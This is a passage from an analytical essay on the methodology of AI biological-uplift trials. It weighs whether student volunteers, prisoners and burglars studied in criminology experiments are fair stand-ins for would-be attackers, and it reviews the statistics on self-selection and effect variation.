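Existence proofs show that a task can be done, though, and give little evidence about uplift. Four people in the AI group also finished, but since others managed without AI, nobody can tell whether any of the four needed it. The conditions also matter. In the small trial at Los Alamos, observers helped participants who got stuck, so a finished product there shows only that a beginner can succeed with an expert nearby.

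Failure is much weaker evidence. Even if every volunteer in a trial fails, an attacker may succeed by being more skilled, trying for longer or choosing another method. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others. Volunteers may also all fail by chance. If all 77 people in a group failed, the true success rate among people just like them could still be as high as 3.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

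Volunteers' failure carries over to attackers who have no relevant advantage over them. The Boston students had working equipment, legal supplies and no need to hide, so their low success rate is mildly reassuring about equally inexperienced people who have none of these advantages and no more time. It is not reassuring about trained microbiologists, whom Active Site's limit on laboratory experience would have kept out of the trial. A company that hopes to rely on a negative result therefore has good reason to recruit the most capable participants it can find, even if most attackers would be less capable.

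## How do volunteers and students differ from other people?

Self-selection is the difference between a sample and a population that arises because people choose whether to take part. The participants in an uplift study choose more than once. They have to notice the advertisement, have enough free time, decide to apply, pass the screening and keep turning up. Each step loses some kinds of people faster than others, and the losses multiply:

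share of a group that finishes = share that sees the advertisement × share of those who are free × share of those who apply × share of those who pass screening × share of those who stay

Suppose students make up 10% of a city's adults, and researchers there run a trial like Active Site's in Boston, with four-hour sessions every weekday for eight weeks. The numbers in the last column of this table are invented.

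| Step | Whom it favours | Students' chance of getting through, relative to other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the advertisement | People on campuses and recruitment sites | 4 times |
| Can spare the time | People with no weekday job or small children | 3 times |
| Applies | People who are curious about biology or AI and content with the pay | 1.5 times |
| Passes screening | People with little laboratory experience who accept random assignment and safety rules | Equal |
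| Stays to the end | People who enjoy the work or want the bonus | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these figures imply that a student is 22.5 times as likely as another adult to finish. Students would then make up about 71% of the finishers, even though they were at most four times as likely as other adults to get through any single step.

The real trial had a similarly narrow mix of participants. Hong and colleagues report an average age of about 23 or 24 in each group. Only 22 of the 153 participants said they had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet-only group and 13 from the AI group. Because these numbers were so close, the losses probably did little harm to the comparison between the groups, but they left a more select set of people.

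A would-be attacker could drop out at any of these steps. Someone hiding an interest in biological weapons would probably not apply to Active Site's study, because participants worked in a supervised laboratory, on computers that tracked their searches and their use of AI.

### What research on volunteers has found

Researchers can measure the bias from self-selection only when they also know something about the people who stayed away. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, give a rare example, a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers. The number of trees that each grower owned was already on record. Growers who answered the first letter had 456 trees on average, compared with 329 for all growers and 290 for those who never answered. The formula for the bias is:

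bias = share who did not respond × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

After the first letter, 90% had not responded, and the bias was 0.90 × (456 − 315), or about 127 trees. Two more letters brought in less eager growers and cut the bias to 56 trees, although 59% never replied.

Researchers usually don't know the average among non-respondents, so Rosnow and Rosenthal advise working out the likely direction of the bias instead. The bias is a serious problem for uplift studies because hardly anyone in a city volunteers for an eight-week trial. The share who did not respond is therefore close to 1, and by the formula, the bias is almost as large as the difference between volunteers and everyone else.

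Volunteering is also a fairly stable habit. Across ten studies that Rosnow and Rosenthal collected, the median reliability of volunteering was 0.52, with a range of 0.22 to 0.97. A reliability of 0 would mean that whether a person volunteered once did not help predict whether they would do so again.

The psychologists Rosnow and Rosenthal reviewed the traits of volunteers in the 1970s. *5.4 Practical Considerations*, a chapter of a university textbook, summarizes their finding that, on average, volunteers are more educated than other people, score higher on intelligence tests, have a greater need for approval and are more interested in the research topic. Rosnow and Rosenthal add that volunteers seem especially responsive to hints about what the experimenter hopes to find.

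A need for approval probably makes participants in an uplift study follow the rules. Only four of the 76 people in Boston's internet-only group admitted to using AI for help with the study, though people who want approval might also be reluctant to admit it. The same need could lead people in the AI group to rely on the chatbot more than they otherwise would, since they know the study is about AI. An attacker has no experimenter to please and would presumably drop a tool that wasn't helping.

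Volunteers and students resemble other people in some ways that one might not expect. Falk, Meier and Zehnder found in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences* that students who had been more generous in an unrelated charity appeal were no more likely to sign up for experiments. In a game that measures trust, students and members of the public behaved very similarly.

An unrepresentative sample, such as a group of volunteers, biases the estimated effect of a treatment only if its members respond to the treatment differently from other people. Rosnow and Rosenthal say volunteers sometimes do. The long dispute over student samples is mostly about how often this happens with students.

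### The case against students, and the defence

The psychologist David Sears made the best-known case against student samples in a 1986 article, *College Sophomores in the Laboratory*. He argued that social psychology had based its picture of human nature on a narrow group, who have less settled attitudes, stronger cognitive skills and a greater tendency to comply with authority than older adults. Studying participants with less settled attitudes would make people in general seem easier to persuade than they are. For uplift studies, the differences in cognitive skill and compliance are more worrying.

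In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that psychologists draw most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, and that people from these societies are often outliers, in everything from visual perception to ideas of fairness. If they are right, recruiting Boston electricians instead of Boston undergraduates would solve only the problems specific to students, because both groups come from a WEIRD society.

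*Students as Experimental Participants* (Druckman and Kam, 2009) is the most thorough defence of student samples. Druckman and Kam point out that Sears made a conceptual argument and offered no evidence that using students had led researchers to wrong conclusions. They also think that critics should carry the burden of proof, by naming a trait on which students are unusual and explaining why it would change the effect of the treatment.

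Druckman and Kam support this with simulations of an experiment on political persuasion. They first assume that a message moves everybody's opinion by 4 points. Any sample then gives the right answer on average, however odd its members are. Next they assume that the effect depends on how settled a person's opinions already are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

effect = 5 − 5 × (how settled the person's opinions are)

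Druckman and Kam simulate samples of 200 people in which a message moves someone with wholly unsettled opinions by 5 points and has no effect on someone with firm opinions. In the student sample, 90% have wholly unsettled opinions and 10% have firm ones, so the average effect is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. The average effect is 2.5 points in a random sample of the public and 0.5 points in a sample of party convention delegates, 90% of whom have firm opinions.

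Here the student sample overstates the effect on the public by 2 points. But the random sample's estimate of 2.5 is also inaccurate for people whose opinions are very firm or very unsettled. It is better to measure this trait and estimate how the effect changes with it. When Druckman and Kam do this, all three samples recover the true formula on average, even though only 20 of the 200 simulated students have firm opinions. They conclude that, once researchers have measured the right trait, a student sample will mislead them only if the students hardly differ on that trait.

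This is a strong argument, and much more useful to the dispute than general complaints about undergraduates. But researchers have to know which trait matters and measure it, which is difficult. An estimate that is right on average is also less reassuring when it is very noisy, as Druckman and Kam acknowledge. With 20 students of the rarer type, about ten are in each group, and if only one person in 15 succeeds at the task, as in Boston, most groups of ten would contain one success or none.

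The Boston trial also falls under their exception. On a six-point scale of previous experience with virus production techniques, the average score was 0.2 in one group and 0.1 in the other, so participants hardly differed in a trait that could plausibly change how much AI helps.

### Comparisons of students with other adults

The largest comparison is Peterson's *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001), a second-order meta-analysis. It combined 30 earlier meta-analyses, with more than 350,000 participants in total, to compare students with other adults on 65 behavioural or psychological relationships. According to a cover story from the Association for Psychological Science, nearly one in five of these relationships was positive in one group and negative in the other, and for 29%, one group's effect was at least twice as large as the other's.

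Those figures probably overstate how much being a student affects the results. Peterson compared separate sets of studies, which could have differed in their methods as well as their participants, and two effects close to zero can easily have opposite signs by chance. Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, add that Peterson's non-students were often just another narrow group, such as housewives.

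Hanel and Vione compared students with the general public on 12 measures of personality and attitudes in 59 countries. Students varied about as much among themselves as the public did. This supports Druckman and Kam, because researchers can look for effect modifiers in a sample with plenty of variation. But the average differences between students and the public were sometimes substantial and followed no consistent pattern from country to country. The British Psychological Society quotes their conclusion that generalising from students is problematic as long as nobody knows what predicts these differences. A researcher therefore could not correct a result by assuming, for example, that students are more open to new experience than the public.

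Mock-jury studies have compared students with other adults on a task that requires more careful thought than a questionnaire. Bornstein's review found no significant difference in most of these studies, according to the commentary *Perception of Remorse by Mock Jurors in a Capital Murder Trial*. *Reality check* (McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman, 2010) did find differences between 138 students and 240 representative jurors in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender. The students enjoyed effortful thinking more, while the representative jurors were more punitive and found the clinical expert's testimony more persuasive.

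The difference over the testimony matters more here, because a student sample would have understated how much the expert changed people's minds. People may differ similarly in how readily they accept a chatbot's advice, but a single mock hearing is weak evidence for that.

### Repeating experiments in convenience and national samples

A cleaner test is to run the same experiment on two kinds of people. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 survey experiments that researchers had first run on nationally representative samples of Americans and then repeated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wanted to know why, as earlier work had shown, the average effects in the two kinds of sample were similar.

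One explanation was that people respond to these treatments in much the same way, so it hardly matters who takes part. The other was that responses vary a lot, but for reasons unrelated to whether someone works on Mechanical Turk. To decide between them, the researchers estimated the effects separately by gender, age (in three groups), education, race, ideology and party.

Coppock and colleagues made 393 comparisons between a group's effect in the national sample and its effect in the online sample. The two effects differed significantly in 59 cases, or 15%, but were never significant in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most groups' effects were close to the overall average. They concluded that the samples agreed mainly because the effects varied little from person to person.

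If the true effects had been identical, chance would have produced significant differences in about 5% of comparisons, or 20 cases. The excess suggests that some differences are real, though the comparisons overlap, because the same person can count as a woman, a graduate and a Democrat. The paper's headline figure of 101,745 survey responses also overstates the evidence. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a list of corrections from 2026, explains that this total counts some people several times and that the analyses used 69,599 observations. None of the corrections changes the paper's conclusions.

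Other replications have found broadly similar results. Political scientists have since run four experiments on international relations in seven democracies, including India, Israel and Nigeria, and again found that the results carried over well because the effects varied little. But Krupnikov and Levine (2014) found weaker agreement between samples when they had reason to expect a treatment to affect some groups more than others.

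In *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that all treatment effects vary, and that the useful question is by how much, which depends on the subject of the study. Results from survey experiments are therefore good evidence about survey experiments, but not necessarily about other kinds of study. Coppock and colleagues also warn that not every convenience sample is suitable for studying every treatment. They note that they tested what happens when the people change but the treatment, outcome and setting stay the same.

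### Do the reassuring results apply to uplift studies?

Students differ from other people more consistently in skill than in attitudes, and laboratory work depends on skill far more than answering a survey does.

Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman (2022) compared undergraduates' literacy with that of the general population in 32 countries. The median gap was 0.56 standard deviations, which puts the average student above roughly 71% of the population. The gap was almost the same when they compared students with non-students aged 16 to 25, so youth does not explain it. The gaps in numeracy were similarly large.

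The Boston participants were probably even more select. Hong and colleagues gave 127 of them a test of nonverbal reasoning on which the average person scores 100, and the two groups averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm. Participants took the test at the end of the trial, so the high average may partly reflect who stayed. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture.

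If people with average reasoning scores had done the same task, a rough calculation suggests that 35% to 40% would have succeeded without AI, rather than 55%, and 50% to 55% with AI, rather than 69%. This assumes that the relationship between reasoning and success holds for them too, and that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. AI would still have added about 14 percentage points, as it did in the trial, but the risk ratio would have been nearly 1.4 rather than 1.25.

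So the Boston sample probably overstates how often equally inexperienced people of average ability would succeed, and may slightly understate the relative benefit of AI to them. The first conclusion is much firmer because a success rate describes a population. *Student Samples in Research*, a handbook chapter on when such samples are acceptable, holds that a sample most needs to be representative when it is used to describe a population.

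The second conclusion assumes that AI helps good and poor reasoners by the same factor, which the trial could barely test. AI's effect on the odds was an estimated 0.94 times as large for someone one standard deviation better at reasoning, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 2.27. Good reasoners could therefore gain less than half as much from AI as other people, or more than twice as much. For previous experience with language models, the estimate was 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. If anything, experienced users gained less. One would expect the opposite if beginners were held back by not knowing how to use a chatbot, though everyone in the trial had received four hours of training.

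Desk-based trials are somewhat closer to survey experiments because participants mostly read and write. The evidence from survey experiments therefore gives a little more reason to trust a convenience sample in these trials, at least when the aim is to learn whether AI helps other educated beginners. But answering hard biology questions still depends on skill, and Krupnikov and Levine's result suggests caution when there is good reason to expect the effect to vary between people.

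The difference in target population is a bigger problem than the difference in task. In the 27 survey experiments, both the convenience and the national samples represented the American public more or less well, and Coppock and colleagues compared large groups within it, such as women or people over 60. Would-be attackers are a tiny group. If one adult in 100,000 were a would-be attacker (an invented figure), a random sample as large as all 69,599 observations would include fewer than one on average. Convenience and national samples could therefore agree closely even if AI helped would-be attackers far more, or far less, than it helped everyone else.

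## Do students decide and perform as real offenders do?

Researchers can't compare volunteers with would-be attackers in an uplift study, but criminologists have made a similar comparison for ordinary crime. Much of what they know about how people decide to break the law comes from asking undergraduates to imagine breaking it. *Deciphering decision-making* (Niebuhr, 2019) reports that more than 30 studies had used hypothetical scenarios by 2010, many of them with students. Some criminologists worried that students were poor substitutes for offenders, so they asked both groups the same questions. Others had both groups act out the same crime.

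The studies covered crimes such as drunk driving, theft and robbery, which have little in common with making a biological weapon. The researchers also measured how offenders think and perform, not how much a tool such as AI helps them. Even so, these studies directly test whether students behave like people who have committed crimes, which comparisons of students with the general public cannot do.

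### What students and offenders weigh up

Most of the research on decisions tests rational choice theory, which holds that people weigh the costs and benefits of a crime before committing it. Participants read a short scenario about a crime, list its possible good and bad consequences, and rate how likely and how serious each one is. They then estimate the chance that they would commit the crime.

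Bouffard, Bry and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond the "Science of Sophomores"*, used this method with university students and a younger group of offenders held in institutions. One scenario involved shoplifting batteries. Both groups mentioned legal trouble more often than any other cost, and they listed similar numbers of costs and benefits. But 48% of the students expected to feel guilty, compared with 16% of the offenders. Students who rated the costs as more likely and more serious also said they were less likely to steal. In Niebuhr's summary, this link appears only for the students, while expected benefits mattered to both groups. Bouffard and colleagues concluded that findings from students may not apply to offenders, though the difference in age could explain some of the gap.

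Five years later, Bouffard and Exum (2013), in *Rational choice beyond the classroom*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a drunk-driving scenario to 760 undergraduates and 1,013 prisoners in the same US state. The groups differed greatly in age, sex, race and criminal record, yet they named similar costs and benefits and rated them similarly. Those ratings also predicted intentions to drive drunk in much the same way in both groups.

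The second study had older offenders and a different crime, and either change could explain the new result. Niebuhr varied the crime but not the people, giving 428 male prisoners and 112 male students three scenarios each. The two groups were again similar on drunk driving but differed more on robbing a shop and getting into a fight. In the robbery scenario, 61% of the students listed being hurt or killed as a possible cost, compared with 37% of the prisoners. For hurting or killing somebody else, the figures were 41% of students and 13% of prisoners.

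Niebuhr suggests that students and offenders diverge as crimes become more serious. Experience of the crime may also matter. 55% of the students had driven drunk, as had 81% of the prisoners, so the drunk-driving scenario largely compared offenders with offenders. Only 3% of the students had robbed a shop. Fighting fits this explanation less well, because 43% of the students had hit someone and their answers still differed from the prisoners'. If experience matters, the agreement on drunk driving gives little support for using students in uplift studies, since presumably none of them has tried to make a weapon.

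Most of the prisoners had never robbed a shop either. The odds of reporting any chance of committing the robbery were about six times as high for the 12% who had, after adjustment for age, ethnicity and other factors. Whether a prisoner had committed this particular crime therefore gave Niebuhr a good deal of information beyond the fact of imprisonment.

The evidence that students and prisoners decide about robbery in different ways is weaker. Niebuhr reports that the seriousness of the costs had a significantly different influence on the two groups. But the estimate in the table, 0.000 with a standard error of 0.004, is too close to zero to be significant. Many people also left answers blank, which reduced this analysis to 65 students and 163 prisoners. Samples that small could easily miss real differences, so this study alone would not be convincing evidence that the groups are similar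 on drunk driving. Bouffard and Exum's much larger samples make that similarity more believable.

Even when students and offenders reason alike, they may not be equally likely to act. In Niebuhr's study, prisoners estimated their chance of driving drunk in the scenario at 49% on average, compared with 27% for students. Students could therefore show which considerations matter to offenders but badly understate how often offenders would act.

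People who would never commit a crime may reveal little about what influences those who might. Bouffard and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Decker, Wright and Logie varied the risks and rewards of a hypothetical burglary. People with no criminal history hardly responded to the changes, because few of them would consider burglary at all. For the same reason, asking students whether a chatbot would tempt them to attempt an attack would reveal almost nothing about people who might be tempted. Uplift studies avoid this problem by telling participants what to do, so they can measure whether AI helps people who try, but not whether it leads more people to try.

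Evidence that students resemble the general public does not show that they resemble serious offenders. *Assessing the validity of college samples*, a research note based on the US National Youth Survey, found that college students and the general population reported almost the same behaviours, with only minor differences in attitudes and in how often they did things. This suggests that students are not unusually law-abiding, which is useful to criminologists studying the minor offences that many people commit. But serious offenders, like would-be attackers, are too few to affect the public's averages much, so students could match the public and still differ greatly from armed robbers.

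### Burglars and students in the same house

Uplift studies measure performance, so research on how well offenders carry out a crime is more relevant than research on what they consider beforehand. Burglary is convenient to study because researchers can stage one without harming anybody.

In *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, Nee, White and colleagues recruited six former burglars and six male postgraduates. Each burglar had been active for at least five years and had committed several hundred burglaries. The researchers turned away four prospective student participants because they had some history of offending. Householders were reluctant to let ex-burglars into their homes, so the team borrowed a house that the police used for interviews and stocked it with laptops, phones, wallets and other things that burglars like to take.

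Each man wore a camera on his head, walked through the house and touched whatever he would have stolen. He also burgled a simple computer model of the same house. Half of each group started with the real house and half with the model.

All six burglars entered the real house at the back, and all six students used the front door, in full view of the street. The burglars spent 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable goods, compared with 20% for the students. Their median haul was worth £4,875, against £3,945 for the students, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The value of the students' hauls also varied much more, with a range of £3,520 compared with £850 for the burglars.

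In the computer version, the burglars again entered at the back and took more valuable goods than the students. The two groups differed much less in how they spent their time (44% against 37%). Nee and colleagues thought the simple graphics had made it too obvious what to steal. An uplift study could likewise hide a difference in skill if its harmless substitute task removes the hardest decisions.

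With six people in each group, these numbers are very rough. The groups also differed in much more than their experience of burglary. The burglars had criminal records and had probably led very different lives from the postgraduates, and any of these differences could have affected how they behaved in the house.

### Practice at burglary or criminality in general?

A later study added a third group to deal with this problem. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) compared 56 experienced burglars, 50 other offenders who had never committed burglary, and 55 non-offenders. Both offender groups were in British prisons. The researchers recruited the non-offenders through job centres and community centres, some with food banks, and matched the groups on age, ethnicity, income and type of job. The offenders had fewer qualifications, but leaving out those with none did not change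 the main results.

Each participant sat at a laptop and explored a virtual terrace of five houses. He chose one, broke in and took whatever he wanted. Everyone was told to treat it as a real burglary and remember that the police might arrive.

The third group makes the results easier to interpret. If burglars differ from other offenders as well as from non-offenders, the cause is probably something specific to burglary, such as practice. If the two offender groups behave alike but differ from non-offenders, the cause is more likely to be something offenders share, such as their attitude to crime or their time in prison.

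| Measure | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a house at the end of the terrace | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Distance covered before entering | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Time inside the house | 8.3 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Number of items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |
| Discomfort during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

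The choice of house is the best evidence that practice matters. End houses are easier to get into and out of, and burglars chose them far more often than other offenders or non-offenders did. The 29-percentage-point gap between burglars and other offenders is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002, by a simple test on the reported counts). Other offenders chose these houses no more often than non-offenders did, so people do not seem to learn which house to pick from a criminal past alone.

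The other measures support the idea much less firmly. Burglars looked around more than non-offenders before choosing, but the difference between burglars and other offenders could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Other offenders fell between burglars and non-offenders on the number, weight and bulk of the items taken, and did not differ significantly from either group. Nee and colleagues report a significant difference in how many people entered at the back (p = 0.04), but their test statistic, a chi-squared of 5.19 with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07.

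They also argue that burglars concentrated on the floor with the main bedrooms, where the best goods tend to be. Burglars spent significantly more time there than on the ground floor and the other two groups did not, but this is poor evidence that the groups differ. All three spent close to 45% of their time on the bedroom floor, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them.

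Most surprisingly, the burglars' haul was worth no more than anyone else's. Nee and colleagues explain that the non-offenders took large televisions and computers, which a real burglar would struggle to carry away. Participants in the simulation could make as many trips to the hallway as they liked, and everything they left there counted as stolen. The burglars seem to have searched more skilfully. About a quarter of them found the three most valuable small items, in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet, compared with roughly one in seven other offenders and one in nine non-offenders.

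This explanation is plausible, though the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. It also suggests that if the scoring of a staged task ignores the constraints on real offenders, beginners can score as well as experts by doing things that would fail in practice. A grader might similarly give high marks to a student's laboratory plan that depends on equipment an attacker could not buy without attracting attention.

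Earlier experiments give more support to the idea that practice improves burglars' performance. Nee and colleagues review two studies from the 1990s in which people looked at photographs of houses and later tried to recognise details relevant to burglary. Young burglars did best, followed by other offenders, then police officers, then students. Another study found that experienced burglars were better than inexperienced ones at spotting valuable goods and getting into a house. Meenaghan (2020) reviews this research and finds that burglars appear to navigate more efficiently than householders, students, police officers and offenders who do not burgle.

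Talent could also explain the burglars' advantage, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a career in burglary, and those with a talent for it may keep doing it for longer. In the 2019 study, only 13 of the 50 other offenders in the comparison group reported repeated experience of theft or similar crimes, so the advantage could come from practice at stealing in general rather than burglary in particular. The researchers also decided who counted as an expert partly from what the men said while burgling the virtual house. They then compared the groups on that same task, so the selection may have exaggerated the difference.

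Some criminologists doubt that offenders have much skill. Gottfredson and Hirschi argued in 1990 that crime is easy and mostly results from poor self-control, and the equal value of the three groups' hauls fits their view fairly well. But even if burglary takes little skill, the Boston trial's low success rates suggest that producing a virus in a laboratory is difficult.

### First-time attackers

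Four of the burglars in the 2019 study estimated that they had committed two burglaries a week for about ten years, or roughly a thousand each. Hardly anyone who attempts a biological attack will have carried one out before. The burglars' advantage over students therefore comes largely from practice at the crime itself, which biological attackers would also lack.

For this reason, the more relevant comparison is between the other offenders and the non-offenders. Both groups were attempting a first burglary, but only the other offenders had a criminal past. The two groups performed similarly. Nee and colleagues found no significant difference in how far they explored before entering or in what they took, and both groups chose the end houses at similar rates. The main differences were that the other offenders searched for about a quarter longer and felt less comfortable doing so.

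This gives modest support to using law-abiding volunteers as substitutes for first-time offenders, at least on a short task with clear instructions, but it is far from proving that the two perform equally well. For example, the data are compatible with other offenders being anywhere from 24 percentage points less likely to 14 points more likely than non-offenders to choose a house at the end. It is also unclear how closely ordinary prisoners resemble people who want to cause mass casualties.

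Offenders may well differ from volunteers in temperament as well as knowledge. *Social Preferences as an Individual Difference in Offender Decision-making* found that offenders made smaller offers than non-offenders in two bargaining games, and attributed this to differences in risk-taking and in how people weigh the future. Such traits have far more opportunity to affect behavior during a project lasting months than during an hour with a virtual house.

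Another difference between burglary and biology is that burglars learn their skills mainly by burgling, while people learn to grow cells or assemble DNA through lawful study and work. Someone planning a first attack could therefore already have 20 years of laboratory experience. The experiments with photographs suggest that lawful experience can help with a criminal task. Police officers recognised more of the relevant details than students did, presumably because some officers had dealt with burglaries at work.

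Research on expertise therefore supports recruiting laboratory technicians more than it supports recruiting convicts. The Boston trial excluded technicians by limiting participants' experience. Participants' lack of criminal experience probably mattered little for the tasks Active Site set, but it could matter more for parts of an attack that have no lawful equivalent, such as secretly obtaining materials.

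These criminology experiments are mostly evidence about baseline success rates. To find out whether burglars gain more or less than students from outside help, researchers would have to give help to half of each group. In the virtual terrace, for example, they could give half of the burglars, half of the other offenders and half of the non-offenders a floor plan showing where people usually keep valuables. If the plan improved the non-offenders' results much more than the burglars', practice would be an effect modifier. If it helped the other offenders and the non-offenders equally, that would be some evidence that a criminal past does not change how much a first-time burglar gains from help.

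### The offenders who got caught

Most of the offenders in this research were in prison. Critics argue that prisoners have failed at crime, and that more successful offenders might think and act differently. Prisoners can also choose whether to take part. Nee and colleagues recruited participants with the help of prison officers and trusted prisoners, who may have known mainly the men willing to talk about their crimes.

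Nee and colleagues reply that many imprisoned burglars are in prison for other crimes, and that interviews with prisoners and with active burglars have produced very similar accounts of how burglars choose and search houses. They add that burglars offend so often that those who are free today are likely to be in prison next year.

Police in England and Wales cleared about 17% of burglaries, according to figures that Nee and colleagues cite. As a rough estimate, if every burglary carried the same independent 17% risk of being caught, a burglar would have about a 2% chance (0.83^20) of getting away with all of the first 20. Skilled burglars presumably face a lower risk each time, but few could go on for years without being caught at least once, so prison samples should include plenty of competent burglars.

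The same reasoning does not work for biological attacks. Someone who makes a single attempt does not risk arrest repeatedly, so a careful person may never be caught. A person who tries for a few months, fails and quietly gives up may also leave no trace. Researchers who study convicted weapons-seekers will therefore see mainly those who attracted attention or went far enough to be arrested. These people may be less careful than the rest, and they could be more or less skilled.

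## Does it matter that participants mean no harm and risk nothing?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, points out that uplift researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to make assumptions about which of a terrorist's traits their participants most need to share.

Studies avoid recruiting people who intend harm mainly for safety. In a trial like Active Site's in Boston, both groups practise in a working laboratory for eight weeks, so even the people without AI would leave better able to carry out an attack. An ethics board could hardly accept that risk to the public. The researchers might also be breaking the law, since the United States makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or attempt to, and anyone who knowingly trained a person for that purpose could face charges too. Recruiting such people openly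 would probably fail anyway, because a person who admitted to planning an attack would expect the researchers to call the police.

Intent could affect a study's result by changing who attempts the task, the conditions they work in, whether they have moral doubts and how hard they try. Some of these make volunteers look more capable than attackers, and others less.

### Who would make an attempt

Uplift studies measure how well people do once they try, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people would try:

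successful attacks = number of people who attempt one × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people would attempt an attack without AI, each with a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.5. AI then raises their chance to 7.5% and encourages five less capable people to try, each with a 3% chance. The expected number of successes is now 10 × 7.5% + 5 × 3% = 0.9, or 1.8 times the original number. An uplift study that perfectly measured AI's effect on the original 10 people would find a risk ratio of 1.5, which understates the increase in successful attacks.

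Fear, by contrast, will make some would-be attackers give up, since they may risk prison, injury or death, while volunteers have nothing to be afraid of. How many would give up depends on how attackers respond to risk, and much of the evidence on that comes from ordinary crime.

In *Perceptual deterrence among active residential burglars*, Decker, Wright and Logie presented hypothetical burglaries to 48 active burglars and to matched non-offenders, varying the chance of arrest, the severity of the penalty and the likely reward. The burglars were far more willing to offend than the non-offenders, but a higher chance of arrest deterred many of them. A harsher penalty mattered only in combination with the chance of arrest or the expected reward.

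If attackers resemble burglars in this respect, some would stop when they had to buy something suspicious, which volunteers never have to do. A trial that starts in a stocked laboratory would then overstate how many attackers would get that far.

Prisoners may even be more cautious than students, at least with small sums. Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2022), in *Inmates’ Knowledge, Perceptions, and Preferences*, gave 489 male prisoners and 160 students in the Czech Republic five units each. Participants could stake any number of them on a lottery with equal chances of tripling the stake and losing it. Each unit staked returned 1.5 units on average, so anyone indifferent to risk would have staked all five. The students staked an average of 3.4 and the prisoners 3.0. Prisoners also rated themselves less willing to take risks, at 6 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.24 for students.

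This is weak evidence that offenders are cautious by nature. Prison staff chose which prisoners took part, and the prisoners' stakes were postage stamps, while the students' were tokens worth cash. Czech prisoners use stamps as an unofficial currency and to keep in touch with people outside, so losing a stamp may hurt them more than losing 80 euro cents hurts a student. The prisoners had also all been caught, which may have changed how they see risk. They estimated a higher chance of arrest than the students did for all four crimes in the survey.

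*Deterrence Works for Criminals*, an experiment in a German prison, had a different result. Significantly more prisoners than students were risk-seeking, although about 81% of the prisoners were still risk-neutral or risk-averse. When participants had a chance to steal, the threat of punishment deterred prisoners and students to a similar extent.

The type of risk may explain part of the disagreement. Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, found that prisoners and students took similar risks when they could only gain, but that prisoners took more risks when they could lose. In the Czech lottery, nobody could end up poorer than when they arrived. Block and Gerety also found that prisoners responded mainly to the probability of a loss, and students to its size. The burglars' answers likewise depended much more on the chance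 of arrest than on the penalty.

Lotteries for stamps are poor evidence about terrorists, and direct measurements of terrorists' attitudes to risk are scarce. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, has long argued that most terrorist groups are radical in their politics but conservative in their methods. In his view, they keep to guns and bombs because they trust these weapons to work and fear the consequences of failure. The record of attacks fits this account, though groups may also prefer guns and bombs because they are easier to get. Still, a person can be willing to die for a cause but unwilling to spend years on a weapon that might not work.

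If fear of failure keeps people away from unfamiliar weapons, AI could make an attack more likely just by making them more confident, even if that confidence is misplaced. In the Boston trial, Hong and colleagues surveyed participants in the second and eighth weeks. Over that time, the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. People who have not tried AI for laboratory work may therefore expect too much of it. Some might start a project because of this and fail, which would increase attempts more than successes.

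### Working in secret

Hong and colleagues left out two of an attacker's tasks, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They warn against concluding that their participants could have completed a whole project without more expertise or resources. The students' conditions also differed from an attacker's in other ways, some of which made the students' work harder.

| Condition | Participants in Boston | An attacker | Effect on estimates of attackers' success |
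|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Chose from an inventory in a fully equipped laboratory | Has to obtain everything without attracting notice | Overstates |
| Links between tasks | Received ready-made DNA for the virus task, even if they had failed at DNA assembly | Usually needs each stage to work before starting the next | Overstates |
| Checks on the work | Could send DNA to an outside company and have results within 24 hours | May have to avoid outside services | Overstates |
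| Safety | Had safety training and harmless materials | Could get hurt, with nobody to call | Overstates |
| Secrecy | Had nothing to hide | Has to explain purchases, equipment and absences | Overstates |
| Human help | Could not send messages or post questions online | May have accomplices or knowledgeable friends | Understates |
| Study time | Could not study the subject outside the sessions | Can read and practise at any hour | Understates |

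Reliable supplies are a bigger advantage than they might seem, because they make failures easier to diagnose. At Los Alamos, a technician checked beforehand that the task worked with the materials provided, so participants who failed could assume they had made a mistake. An attacker with improvised equipment and doubtful supplies would have many more possible causes to consider. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that in a shared laboratory, one participant can contaminate equipment and spoil the work of the people who use it next.

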